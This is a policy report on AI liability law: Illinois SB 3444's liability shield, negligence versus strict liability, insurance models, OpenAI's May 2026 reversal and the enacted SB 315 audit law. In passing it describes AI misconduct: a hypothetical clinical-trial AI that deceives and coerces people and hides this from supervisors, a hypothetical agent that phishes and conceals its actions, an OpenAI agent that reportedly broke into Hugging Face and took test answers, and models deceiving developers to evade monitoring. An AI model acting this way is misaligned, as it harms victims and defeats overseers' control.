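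| Legal rule | Expected cost if it skips the precaution | Cost if it takes the precaution | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, and the developer can pay in full | $200 million | $50 million | Take it |
| The SB 3444 shield | $0 | $50 million | Skip it |
| Negligence, and the developer can pay only $2 billion | $40 million | $50 million | Skip it |

Under ordinary negligence law, the developer saves $150 million by being careful. The precaution costs $50 million but ends the developer's liability, because a company that took reasonable care owes nothing even if the disaster happens anyway.

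Under the shield, the developer pays no damages whether or not it takes the precaution, so spending the $50 million gives it no legal benefit. The exception for recklessness might change this. If engineers had calculated the odds and managers had ignored them, the victims could argue that the company knowingly disregarded a serious risk. The shield would therefore have been most reliable for a developer that never calculated the odds.

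If the developer can pay only $2 billion, its 2 percent chance of losing that amount is an expected cost of $40 million. That is less than the price of the precaution, so the developer takes the risk. If the disaster happens, the victims recover at most a fifth of their losses. The precaution would be worth buying only if the developer could pay at least $2.5 billion.

A shortage of money is still a poor argument for immunity. If the same precaution cost $30 million, the developer with $2 billion would buy it under negligence law but not under the shield.

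The example exaggerates how much a shield would change in practice. Even without tort liability, a company whose model caused a disaster would lose customers, investors and staff, and would probably face new government restrictions. Many people who work on these models also care about safety for its own sake.

It also exaggerates how well negligence law works. If the developer expects the victims to have only a one in five chance of winning, its expected cost falls from $200 million to $40 million, and it skips the precaution even though it could pay in full. The victims might well have trouble winning, because courts usually require proof that the precaution would *more likely than not* have prevented the harm, and this one would have prevented only half of such disasters. A judge who applied that test strictly could rule for the developer, although some courts relax it.

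### Disasters too large to pay for

The largest AI companies could pay far more than $2 billion, but even they could pay only so much. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so severe that nobody could compensate the victims. The company would go bankrupt or, in the worst cases, no working courts might be left to hear a lawsuit.

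Weil proposes making developers pay for these risks after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial, deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would divide that sum among the hundred victims as punitive damages, so each would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

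This would give even a company that could never pay for the catastrophe a reason to prevent it. But the punitive damages would be 200 times the ordinary damages, and the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio will be constitutional. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness, which Weil admits plaintiffs could rarely prove. A jury would have to estimate the odds of a catastrophe that did not happen, though Weil notes that regulators must make a similar estimate, and make it earlier, when deciding how strict to be. The proposal also would not help if the first serious accident were the catastrophe itself.

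Weil wrote his 2024 article in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until the government regulated frontier AI directly. They doubted that tort law could deal with very large harms.

The limits on what a company can pay strengthen the case for audits and other rules that apply before a disaster, but not the case for SB 3444. The shield would have mattered most for disasters that killed or injured at least 100 people but that a large developer could still pay for. Ordinary damages are a good deterrent for those disasters.

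### Safe harbors tied to a standard

Ball would replace the threat of lawsuits with inspections. A government commission would license private organizations to set safety standards, and a developer could volunteer to meet them and be audited yearly. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over other people's misuse of its models. The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private organization could withdraw the protection if the developer broke the standards. The commission could revoke the license of an organization that ignored violations.

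In the worked example, a good standard would require the $50 million precaution, and the developer would take it to keep its certificate. The incentive would come from the auditor instead of the courts, so the outcome would depend on the standard. Ball wants several private regulators to compete. Competition could encourage better methods, but it could also encourage regulators to attract developers by asking for less. Weil objects that a company has little reason to go beyond a fixed list of requirements, even when it could easily discover something safer.

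California considered a version of this idea in SB 813. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 draft would have let the attorney general designate private certifiers. Developers of models they certified would have had a complete defense against claims for personal injury and property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct. The defense would have applied to injuries of any size and even to reckless developers, so in those respects it was broader than the Illinois shield.

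The committee's analysis was skeptical, warning that immunity discourages careful planning and forces injured people to absorb losses that are not their fault. The attorney general could not have changed a certifier's plan, and each certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organizations likely to qualify. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which rarely agree about lawsuits, both opposed the bill.

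California legislators later reduced the defense to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which victims could have rebutted with evidence. They then dropped the presumption too, according to the successive official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The bill became law on September 9, 2026. Its final summary includes a requirement that a state agency oversee "independent verification organizations" but mentions no protection from lawsuits, which was supposed to attract developers to those organizations.

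Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a narrower federal proposal, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, on June 12, 2025. Under the text published by the U.S. Congress, the bill would protect a developer when its product makes an error while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. The developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model, and a specification of how the model should behave. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* adds that the developer would have to explain the product's limitations and likely failures to the professionals who use it. PolicySoup lists the bill as still in committee.

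Like SB 3444, the RISE Act would give AI developers immunity in return for disclosure. That trade is easier to defend when a doctor uses the AI, because the doctor can check its advice, still owes the patient reasonable care, and usually has malpractice insurance. With the developer immune, victims of a chemical attack could sue only the attacker, who probably could not pay.

### Nuclear plants, anti-terrorism products and vaccines

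Congress has limited companies' liability for rare disasters before, but it has usually demanded more in return than SB 3444 did.

| Law | What the company gets | What the law demands | What victims get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act (1957), nuclear accidents | A cap on liability, now about $16 billion for a large reactor | A federal license, private insurance and payments into a shared pool after a serious accident | Compensation up to the cap, without having to prove fault in a serious accident |
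| SAFETY Act (2002), anti-terrorism products | A cap on liability after a terrorist attack | Federal review of the product, and as much insurance as the government requires | Compensation up to the insured amount, if their claim succeeds |
| National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act (1986) | Protection from most lawsuits over covered vaccines | Federal approval of the vaccine, and a tax on each dose | Compensation from a public fund, without having to prove fault |
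| SB 3444 | Immunity for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly | A published protocol and report, or another route to compliance | Nothing from a developer that was merely careless |

The Price-Anderson Act makes nuclear companies partly responsible for one another's accidents. The operator of each large plant buys $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the large reactors contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together could cover the $10 billion disaster in the worked example. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to PPC Land.

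*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar system for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for a defined class of catastrophes, and victims could sue only the developer. The law would cap the developer's liability well above what it could otherwise pay and require it to carry insurance. Such a cap would increase what a typical developer actually paid. The paper argues that the cap and the single defendant would also keep insurance affordable.

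Weil thinks nuclear power is the wrong model. Engineers know how to make a reactor safe, so the government can limit operators' liability and rely on strict licensing to prevent accidents. But nobody yet knows how to guarantee the safety of an arbitrarily capable AI model. Weil told Politico that covering the largest AI risks without nuclear-style regulation would be "like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks", according to PPC Land. This objection is strong against copying only the cap, but weaker against the 2024 proposal, which would make developers pay much more before the cap applied.

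The SAFETY Act is the closest of the three to SB 3444 because it too concerns harm that a criminal inflicts. Congress passed it after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when makers of products such as bomb detectors feared ruinous lawsuits if a product failed. Before the protection applies, the Department of Homeland Security reviews each product to determine whether it works. For products that pass a more demanding review, the act creates a presumption that can defeat a victim's claim entirely unless the seller misled the department through fraud or willful misconduct. That protection is at least as generous as the Illinois shield. But the SAFETY Act covers products meant to prevent attacks, while SB 3444 would have protected developers whose models had helped to carry one out, without requiring any official to examine the models first.

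The vaccine program is the best evidence that victims can sometimes gain from losing the right to sue. Ball cites estimates that only about half of the money from tort litigation reaches victims, compared with about 85 percent of the vaccine program's spending. Under the program, people with a recognized injury do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A similar fund for AI could spare the victims of a disaster years in court, but SB 3444 did not create one.

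### Making developers carry insurance

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, one of the bill's harshest critics, suggested to Politico that AI companies be required to carry insurance, which he said would encourage insurers "to try to figure out what the risks are realistically".

Insurance could solve the problem of the developer with only $2 billion. A law could require it to insure against the full $10 billion loss. The insurer would then have to charge about $200 million, plus its own costs, if the developer skipped the precaution, but could charge far less if the developer took it. The $50 million precaution would therefore pay for itself, provided the insurer could verify that the developer had taken it.

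Weil would raise the required coverage as a model's dangerous capabilities grew. A developer could release the model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to put up the money. He acknowledges that this is partly regulation, since it would stop some releases before anyone got hurt.

Insurance against AI catastrophes is hard to price because insurers rely on past losses, and no such catastrophe has happened yet. An insurer might charge so much that it blocked a fairly safe model, or so little that it encouraged a dangerous one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI-related losses seen so far. Those losses are far smaller than the disasters in SB 3444, so they provide little evidence of whether an insurer would cover a $10 billion attack, or at what price. An insured developer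 might also become less careful if its insurer could not inspect its work.

### Strict liability instead of immunity

Other states have considered bills that would increase developers' liability. Weil helped design Rhode Island's SB 358, which concerns AI systems that do wrong without anyone telling them to. In his example, a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it did. The user is innocent, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken.

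Under the Rhode Island bill, victims would have to prove that the AI's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model had intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable no matter how careful it had been. Where a tort depends on a state of mind, the court would presume that the AI had the intention a jury would infer from the same behavior in a person, unless the developer rebutted that presumption.

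Rhode Island's SB 358 compares a model's behavior with a human's to decide when victims can recover damages, whereas Illinois's SB 3444 used the comparison to decide when they could not. SB 358 would not help the victims of a terrorist who used a model to make a nerve agent, because the terrorist intended the harm. Those victims would still have to prove negligence.

New York's A08833 would make developers of large models strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the models, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025). Weil explains that such bills focus on bystanders because users who dislike a product's risks can switch to a competitor, while bystanders have no such influence over the developer. The New York bill, introduced in June 2025, was in committee in January 2026.

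Weil prefers strict liability partly because courts ask narrow questions when they apply negligence. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a smaller car would have been safer. Weil expects courts to treat AI companies the same way, checking whether they used well-known safety techniques but not whether they should have built the model.

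In the worked example, a strictly liable developer would take the precaution because its total cost would be $150 million, including $100 million in expected liability, compared with $200 million without the precaution. It would also have a reason to look for further precautions that no court would have thought to require, and to cancel the release if the model was unlikely to earn enough to cover the remaining risk.

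But strict liability works less well than negligence when a developer is short of money. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution is no longer liable, so the precaution is worth buying for any company that can pay at least $2.5 billion in damages. Under strict liability, the precaution only halves the expected damages, so a company would have to be able to pay at least $5 billion before it was worth buying. This makes insurance more important to Weil's plan than it may appear.

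After SB 3444 stalled, the Future of Life Institute published a model state bill that would go further than Rhode Island's. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harms by classing their work as ultrahazardous, or abnormally dangerous. In a summary of the bill, the institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only the company has access to the evidence about a model's design and training. It also complains that developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller businesses that cannot test or fix the model.

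Courts could reach the same result without a new statute. They generally ask whether an activity remains highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Porcaro wrote it after an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several other services. OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible. The agent is known to have taken only the answers to a test, so the incident is a good example of the near misses for which Weil wants punitive damages.

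Whether frontier AI is uncommon depends on how a court describes the activity. Millions of people use chatbots, but only a few companies train the most powerful models.

### Would the shield have survived in court?

Even Senator Cunningham told Politico that Illinois "has a long history of holding corporations responsible for negligence". The Illinois Supreme Court has at least three times struck down laws that limited what injured people could recover. In *Wright v. Central Du Page Hospital Association* (1976), it rejected a $500,000 cap on medical malpractice recoveries.

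In *Best v. Taylor Machine Works* (1997), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a $500,000 cap on damages for pain, suffering and similar losses. It held that the cap arbitrarily favored some wrongdoers at the expense of the most badly injured, which violated the state constitution's ban on special legislation. The court also held that the cap took over judges' power to reduce excessive awards. In *Lebron v. Gottlieb Memorial Hospital* (2010), it struck down caps in medical malpractice cases on the second ground.

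Munis and PPC Land interviewed or quoted several of the bill's critics, but neither mentions anyone applying these decisions to SB 3444. The argument about judges' powers fits the bill poorly because a cap reduces an award that a jury has already made, whereas the shield would have prevented the victims from winning one. Legislatures can generally change the common law, and Illinois already protects doctors from negligence claims when they give free emergency care.

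The ban on special legislation would have been a more serious threat. SB 3444 favored one small group of companies, and it would have let badly injured people sue if there were 99 of them but not if there were 100. The state could have replied that very large losses are harder to insure and therefore need a different rule. Courts usually accept a plausible reason like this, but the judges in *Best* were unwilling to make liability more predictable by burdening the most severely injured.

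## May 2026: OpenAI disowns the shield and Senate Bill 3444 stalls

About five weeks after the April hearing, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not want SB 3444's protection from lawsuits. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who had testified for the bill in April, wrote in new testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* published parts of the testimony, and Miller reprinted them on May 15. That week OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, the audit bill that later became law.

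### Niedermeyer's explanation

Niedermeyer wrote that OpenAI had supported SB 3444 for other reasons. She argued that the bill contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety and helped create a path toward harmonization with "emerging national standards". OpenAI had been silent on the shield, and "some took it as an endorsement of a no liability framework".

The claim of silence fits the April record fairly well, since OpenAI's quoted remarks that month did not defend the shield. OpenAI was also interested in harmonization. In August 2025 Lehane had asked California to treat federal and European commitments as compliance with state law, and SB 3444 included both routes. A company that cared mainly about those routes had reason to support the bill.

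But the bill is hard to separate from its shield, because its sections on safety protocols and transparency reports only set out how a developer can qualify for protection. In the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, both sections begin "In order to satisfy the requirements of" and then cite the section containing the shield.

If legislators had deleted only the liability shield, the bill would still have described how developers could meet its conditions, but meeting them would have had no legal effect. Supporting SB 3444 without its shield therefore meant supporting a different bill, one that required developers to publish a protocol, as a California law already did.

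OpenAI could hardly have overlooked the shield. The official summary on the Illinois General Assembly's page for SB 3444 describes it in the second sentence, although the bill placed it under the bland heading "Frontier model transparency". Readers in April could reasonably assume that OpenAI supported the shield, because the company had said it supported the bill's approach.

A company can support a bill and still object to part of it. Anthropic had proposed pages of amendments to California's SB 1047. In the passages Transformer published, Niedermeyer does not claim that OpenAI had asked Cunningham, even privately, to remove the shield.

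Transformer reports that the bill's sponsor called SB 3444 "an initiative of OpenAI", whereas Cutinello had not made clear whose words they were. If OpenAI brought the bill to Cunningham, it either proposed the shield or accepted it when someone else added it. Niedermeyer does not say which in the published remarks.

OpenAI had also asked for legal protection before. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that in March 2025 the company proposed giving "liability protections including preemption from state based regulations" to developers who voluntarily worked with the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, to review their models. Lehane said part of the incentive should be that companies would not "have to go through the state stuff".

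The proposal may have been mainly about relief from state regulation, so it does not prove that OpenAI wanted immunity from injury lawsuits. Still, SB 3444's federal route similarly offered developers legal protection in return for cooperating with federal evaluators.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI cared most about the compliance routes, was also content to have the shield, and gave the shield up when it became embarrassing. If so, Niedermeyer's account is accurate about what OpenAI had said in public but misleading about what it had supported.

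### Reactions to the reversal

Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, described OpenAI as "backtracking". He thought the company might now better appreciate the stakes, or that Lehane might simply be "reading the room". Either way, he thought the change was good for OpenAI and everyone else.

A less forgiving reader wrote in a comment on the article that OpenAI had testified for a bill containing a liability shield and was now presenting its silence about the shield as neutrality.

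An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that getting legislation right was an iterative process and that the company would now do all it could to get SB 315 enacted. Calling the process iterative suggests that OpenAI had changed its mind, which fits awkwardly with Niedermeyer's suggestion that it had never held the position others attributed to it. Both could be true if the spokesperson meant only OpenAI's new support for audits, but then the comment would not address the shield, which was the part that needed explaining.

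Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, had particular reason to distrust OpenAI, which had subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on California's SB 53. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, published the week after the testimony, Calvin said that OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken SB 53 and its stricter predecessor, and had then helped weaken New York's law.

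Yet Calvin was pleasantly surprised by what OpenAI did in Illinois, having expected it to push for a copy of the California and New York laws, without audits. Everything before Illinois had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard" to him, but this looked more like "a deliberate reset". Since Calvin was a critic with a personal grievance, his view is better evidence of a real change than the company's own statements. But it is mostly evidence about audits, and weaker evidence of what OpenAI had wanted from the shield.

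### Why OpenAI changed its position

Niedermeyer's testimony is the best evidence that public criticism mattered. She was answering people who had read OpenAI's support for the bill as an endorsement of the shield, and she began the disavowal with "We want to be very clear". By then Charlie Bullock and Gabriel Weil had criticized the bill in the press, and most coverage was about mass deaths.

It was also a bad time for an AI company to appear to want immunity. The same issue of Transformer reported two new polls showing overwhelming support for mandatory safety testing. It also reported that the family of a school shooting victim was suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on how to use firearms and when to attack to maximize casualties. Few people following the story would have known that SB 3444 probably would not have covered that case, because a human attacker using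 a gun falls outside its definition of critical harm.

Lehane told Politico a week later that a government role in AI safety "gives confidence to the public." According to Politico, he said OpenAI was asking states for relatively strong rules that could help halt or reverse growing opposition to AI. He was describing a broader strategy, not the shield, but a company trying to win back public trust would have had good reason to drop the shield.

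Disowning the shield was easier for OpenAI because the bill seemed unlikely to become law. Experts had told Munis in April that it was unlikely to pass, and by mid-May it had still not left Cunningham's subcommittee.

This explains why OpenAI lost little by disavowing the bill, but not why it did so. The company could have said nothing and let the bill expire. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI endorsed SB 315, which had a real chance of passing and would impose yearly audits on the company. The two decisions make more sense together if OpenAI wanted credit for supporting a safety bill, since it could not easily get that credit while its name was still attached to SB 3444.

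Events that spring lend some support to Hashim's more generous suggestion, that OpenAI had come to take the risks more seriously. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, had alarmed Washington. More than 30 members of Congress from both parties had signed a letter urging the National Cyber Director to address the threat from AI. Even Senator Ted Cruz, who still warned against stifling innovation, acknowledged that protection against catastrophic risk was needed. OpenAI had just started a cybersecurity program that gave some users more access than others to its most advanced models.

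There is little evidence that these developments changed OpenAI's view of the shield. Niedermeyer does not mention them in the quoted testimony. When OpenAI announced its endorsement of SB 315 in the newsletter issue *Intelligence as a Utility*, it said it liked the bill's focus on the most capable models and the gravest harms, but it did not mention SB 3444 or say that newer models had made it reconsider anything.

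More dangerous models would also have made the shield more valuable to a developer, because they raise the chance of a disaster large enough for the shield to apply. If concern about new models did influence OpenAI, it was probably by making immunity harder to defend politically.

The lobbying plan is better documented because Lehane described it himself. He called it "reverse federalism". With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI would encourage large states to pass matching laws on catastrophic risk until they amounted to a national standard. Lehane said he had modeled the plan on the technology industry's lobbying on data privacy, which secured nearly identical laws in many states after Congress failed to act. Politico noted that privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as giveaways to the industry, particularly because they prevented people from suing over violations.

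The liability shield did not suit this plan because California and New York had no such provision. With one, Illinois would have departed from the pattern that OpenAI wanted other states to follow. Dropping the shield made it easier to describe the three states' laws as one framework.

But the plan does not fully explain the timing. In August 2025, eight months before OpenAI testified for SB 3444, Lehane had already urged other states to follow California's example. Politico described the state campaign as a backup strategy, adopted as the industry's push for a favorable federal law failed. That may be why matching state laws mattered more to OpenAI in May than before. Lehane may also have been making improvised decisions sound more orderly than they were.

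The plan is an even weaker explanation for OpenAI's support for audits, since neither California nor New York required them. For that reason, Calvin had expected OpenAI to oppose them.

OpenAI's later statements fit the plan. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote that state laws should share a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. He did not ask for a liability shield. He warned against "policy creep", meaning provisions beyond that list, which could in principle include new liability as well as new immunity.

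Giving up the shield also did not mean accepting more liability. Politico observed that the state laws OpenAI favored would expose it to "little in the way of new liability for catastrophic harms". Without SB 3444, an injured person in Illinois would have the same negligence claim as before, and it would be just as hard to prove. In his July essay, Lehane said he preferred preventing harm to "relying primarily on accountability afterward". This view is reasonable, and Anthropic's support for audits reflects a similar one, but it does not suggest that OpenAI would welcome a bill like Rhode Island's, which would make developers strictly liable for some harms.

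Public criticism and the lobbying plan are therefore the best-supported reasons, and they reinforced each other. Because the bill was weak, OpenAI gave up almost nothing by acting on them.

### What happened to the bill

SB 3444 was still formally pending when OpenAI disowned the liability shield. On May 15, the day Miller reprinted Niedermeyer's testimony, the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline for the last time, to May 22.

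The bill's repeated extensions were routine and don't show that it had support. Edly-Allen's SB 3312, which had no shield, received the same extensions on the same days, according to the Illinois General Assembly's record of that bill.

By May the deadline also applied to third reading, when the full Senate votes on a bill. To meet it in the ordinary way, SB 3444 had to leave the subcommittee, win approval from the Executive Committee and pass the Senate by May 22. The House would then have had nine days to act before the session's scheduled end on May 31. The bill did not leave the subcommittee.

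On May 22 it went back to the Committee on Assignments. The official record shows no vote on it at any stage.

"Stalled" is therefore a more accurate description of SB 3444 than "defeated", which would imply that a majority of some committee or chamber had rejected it. SB 3312 also stalled, despite gaining ten co-sponsors between April 10 and May 14, although two of its main ideas, published safety frameworks and incident reports, were by then advancing in SB 315.

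Other evidence suggests that the shield had very little support. The bill attracted no co-sponsors in more than three months, its sponsor doubted that the shield would survive, and OpenAI, the company behind the bill, disowned the shield. It is harder to say whether OpenAI's testimony changed the outcome. Cunningham had not called a vote in the five weeks before the testimony, so the bill may well have stalled already.

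In mid-July, BillTrack50 (2026) still listed SB 3444 as in committee and had not recorded it as dead. Illinois legislators return each autumn for a short veto session, mainly to reconsider bills the governor has rejected, but they can also pass other bills. After the fight in April, a revival of the shield in that session would have been news, and none seems to have been reported. The last known action on the bill is its re-referral on May 22.

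Supporters of the shield may get one more opportunity in early January 2027, before the next General Assembly takes office. A senator could then try to add the shield to another pending bill instead of reviving SB 3444. NFIB's *Veto-Session Concludes in Illinois, Lame-Duck Session Scheduled* (2024) reported that legislative leaders had set aside January 2 to 7, 2025, for a possible session just before new members were sworn in.

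## May to July 2026: the audit law that passed, Senate Bill 315

In May, while SB 3444 sat in Cunningham's subcommittee, SB 315 went from a new text to its last vote in 16 days. It could move that fast because the bill was old. Senate President Don Harmon had filed it in January 2025, apparently as a placeholder, and by that March it had cleared a committee and its second reading, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Committee on Assignments released it again on May 7, 2026. Four days later, Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced the whole text with rules for frontier developers.

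### What the negotiators kept and dropped

The new text was part of an eight-bill package that followed months of hearings and private talks. Edly-Allen set aside her own SB 3261 to sponsor it, and attributed the change to "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations. Moore does not report who set the red lines. Anthropic had backed the House version of SB 3261, including its child-safety duties, so someone else probably demanded that those duties be dropped.

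Most of SB 315's wording came from Edly-Allen's other frontier bill, SB 3312, also titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). SB 3312 was evidently adapted from California's SB 53, because one clause still referred to incident reports to "the State of California". The negotiators corrected that clause and dropped a plan for a public computing cluster called ILCompute. They added a yearly audit and whistleblower rules, both of which had counterparts in SB 3261, and chose a reporting deadline and fines that match New York's.

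| | SB 3312 | SB 3261 | SB 315 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes, but the developer did not have to publish the report | Yes, and the developer must publish a redacted report |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Ban on models that pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk | No | Yes | No |
| Child-safety duties for chatbot companies | No | Yes | No |
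| Maximum fine for a large frontier developer | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Legislators addressed part of the child-safety problem in a separate bill. According to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026), that bill passed the Senate 57 to 0 and would require AI companies to detect signs that a user may be suicidal and refer the person to a crisis service.

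Nothing replaced the ban on unreasonably risky models. SB 315 also lacks SB 3261's rule that a developer's plan must be good enough to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk. If a developer's tests show that its model could help a novice make a nerve agent, the developer can still release it without violating SB 315, as long as its published framework allows the release and its reports are truthful. The threat of a negligence suit therefore remains one of the main legal reasons not to release such a model.

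This is close to the bargain Anthropic had offered California in 2024, which combined disclosure with liability for weak protocols.

### The endorsements and the amendments

Both companies endorsed SB 315 in the week Edly-Allen unveiled it. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Capitol News Illinois on May 13 that state laws like this one were "helping to create a de facto nationwide approach" without federal action. James Hartmann, a lobbyist for Anthropic, told the Senate Executive Committee that the company supported the bill.

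OpenAI's reason was consistent with what it had told senators in April. According to Dougherty, Niedermeyer testified then that the federal government was best placed to lead on frontier safety but that Illinois, California and New York could lead in "advancing aligned frameworks". Anthropic put more weight on enforcement. After the House vote, Cesar Fernandez said the bill turned practices the leading labs already followed voluntarily into a baseline for every leading developer. He listed safety frameworks, transparent reporting and whistleblower protection, but not the yearly published audit, which is the part of the law most likely to burden both companies.

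The first version gave few details about how audits would work. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 11, required an "independent audit" that followed "best practices" but did not specify who was qualified to perform one. Edly-Allen filed a second complete text on May 19. A Capitol News Illinois report carried by the newspaper group CNHI says the later amendments reflected requests from the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. The report does not specify who requested which change, and it does not name OpenAI among those who requested any.

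The second text, another Illinois General Assembly *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), tightened the audit rules by adding tests of the auditor's competence and independence and requiring the auditor to explain its methods. It also helped developers by postponing the first audits from 2027 to 2028, letting companies restrict how auditors handle confidential material, and letting them black out trade secrets in the copy that state officials see. Under the May 11 text, officials could have asked for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required.

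The May 19 text added a provision that a company that trained a frontier model was not the "frontier developer" of a version that an unrelated company later modified. The fourth amendment deleted that provision on May 21, according to the Illinois General Assembly's text. The enacted law therefore has no express rule on who is responsible for a modified model, which could matter for models released as free downloads.

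### The votes and the signing

The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, the day before SB 3444 missed its final deadline. All five no votes came from Republicans. The House had been working on its own AI bills, and Moore had been unsure whether the two chambers would agree. But Representative Didech, who had sponsored the House version of SB 3261, took up SB 315 without amending it.

The closest recorded vote came on May 25, when the House voted 66 to 29 to suspend one of its rules, apparently so that a committee could hear the bill the next day. The House passed the bill 110 to 0 on May 27. Cunningham, the senator who had filed the liability shield, became a co-sponsor of SB 315 that day, though it contains no such shield.

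Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 in Chicago on July 6, with representatives of Anthropic present. (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as July 7, but Capitol News Illinois covered the event on July 6.) Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states' laws now amount to a de facto national standard.

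### What developers must do

As enacted, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds as SB 3261, so its heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

Large frontier developers must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, the Act's name for a safety protocol. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

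A frontier developer of any size must publish a *transparency report* when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report need only cover basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. About every three months, a large developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

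Developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The short deadline applies to a narrow set of events. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The main exception, as in SB 3261, is when a model dangerously deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems is not known to have injured anyone, so a similar break-in would probably be reportable under the Act only if the agent had also deceived its developer in this way.

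Large frontier developers also have to register. Each must file a disclosure statement with its addresses, contacts and major owners, and pay a "pro rata" share of the state's cost of running the program. The Act doesn't specify whether the agency should divide that cost equally or by developer size.

The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These fines apply only to large frontier developers, for failures such as not publishing a required document, skipping the audit, making a materially misleading statement, or breaking their own framework. Even the higher fine is at most 0.6 percent of the yearly revenue of any company it could apply to.

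Only the attorney general can sue for these fines. The emergency management agency can itself fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register, after notice and a hearing, although law firms describe the attorney general as the Act's only enforcer. Cities and counties cannot add their own rules, because the Act reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

SB 315 has its own form of deemed compliance, which is much stricter than the one in SB 3444. A developer can comply through a federal law or guidance document that the agency has designated, but not through a European commitment. The federal law or document must require equivalent incident reports and outside audits. A developer that relies on this route violates the Illinois act if it does not meet the federal standard in practice.

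### Which duties begin in 2027 and which in 2028

Published accounts of the law's start dates conflict. Dougherty reported that it takes effect on January 1, 2028, and Governing gave the same date for the main requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine says the registration and whistleblower protection duties begin in 2027 and the framework and audit duties in 2028, but its summary of the dates leaves out incident reports.

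Under the enacted text, the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its duties begin that day, except for two whose own provisions set later dates.

| Start date | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Register and pay fees | Large frontier developers |
| January 1, 2027 | Publish transparency reports, report incidents, avoid misleading statements and respect whistleblower rights | All frontier developers |
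| January 1, 2027 | Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers |
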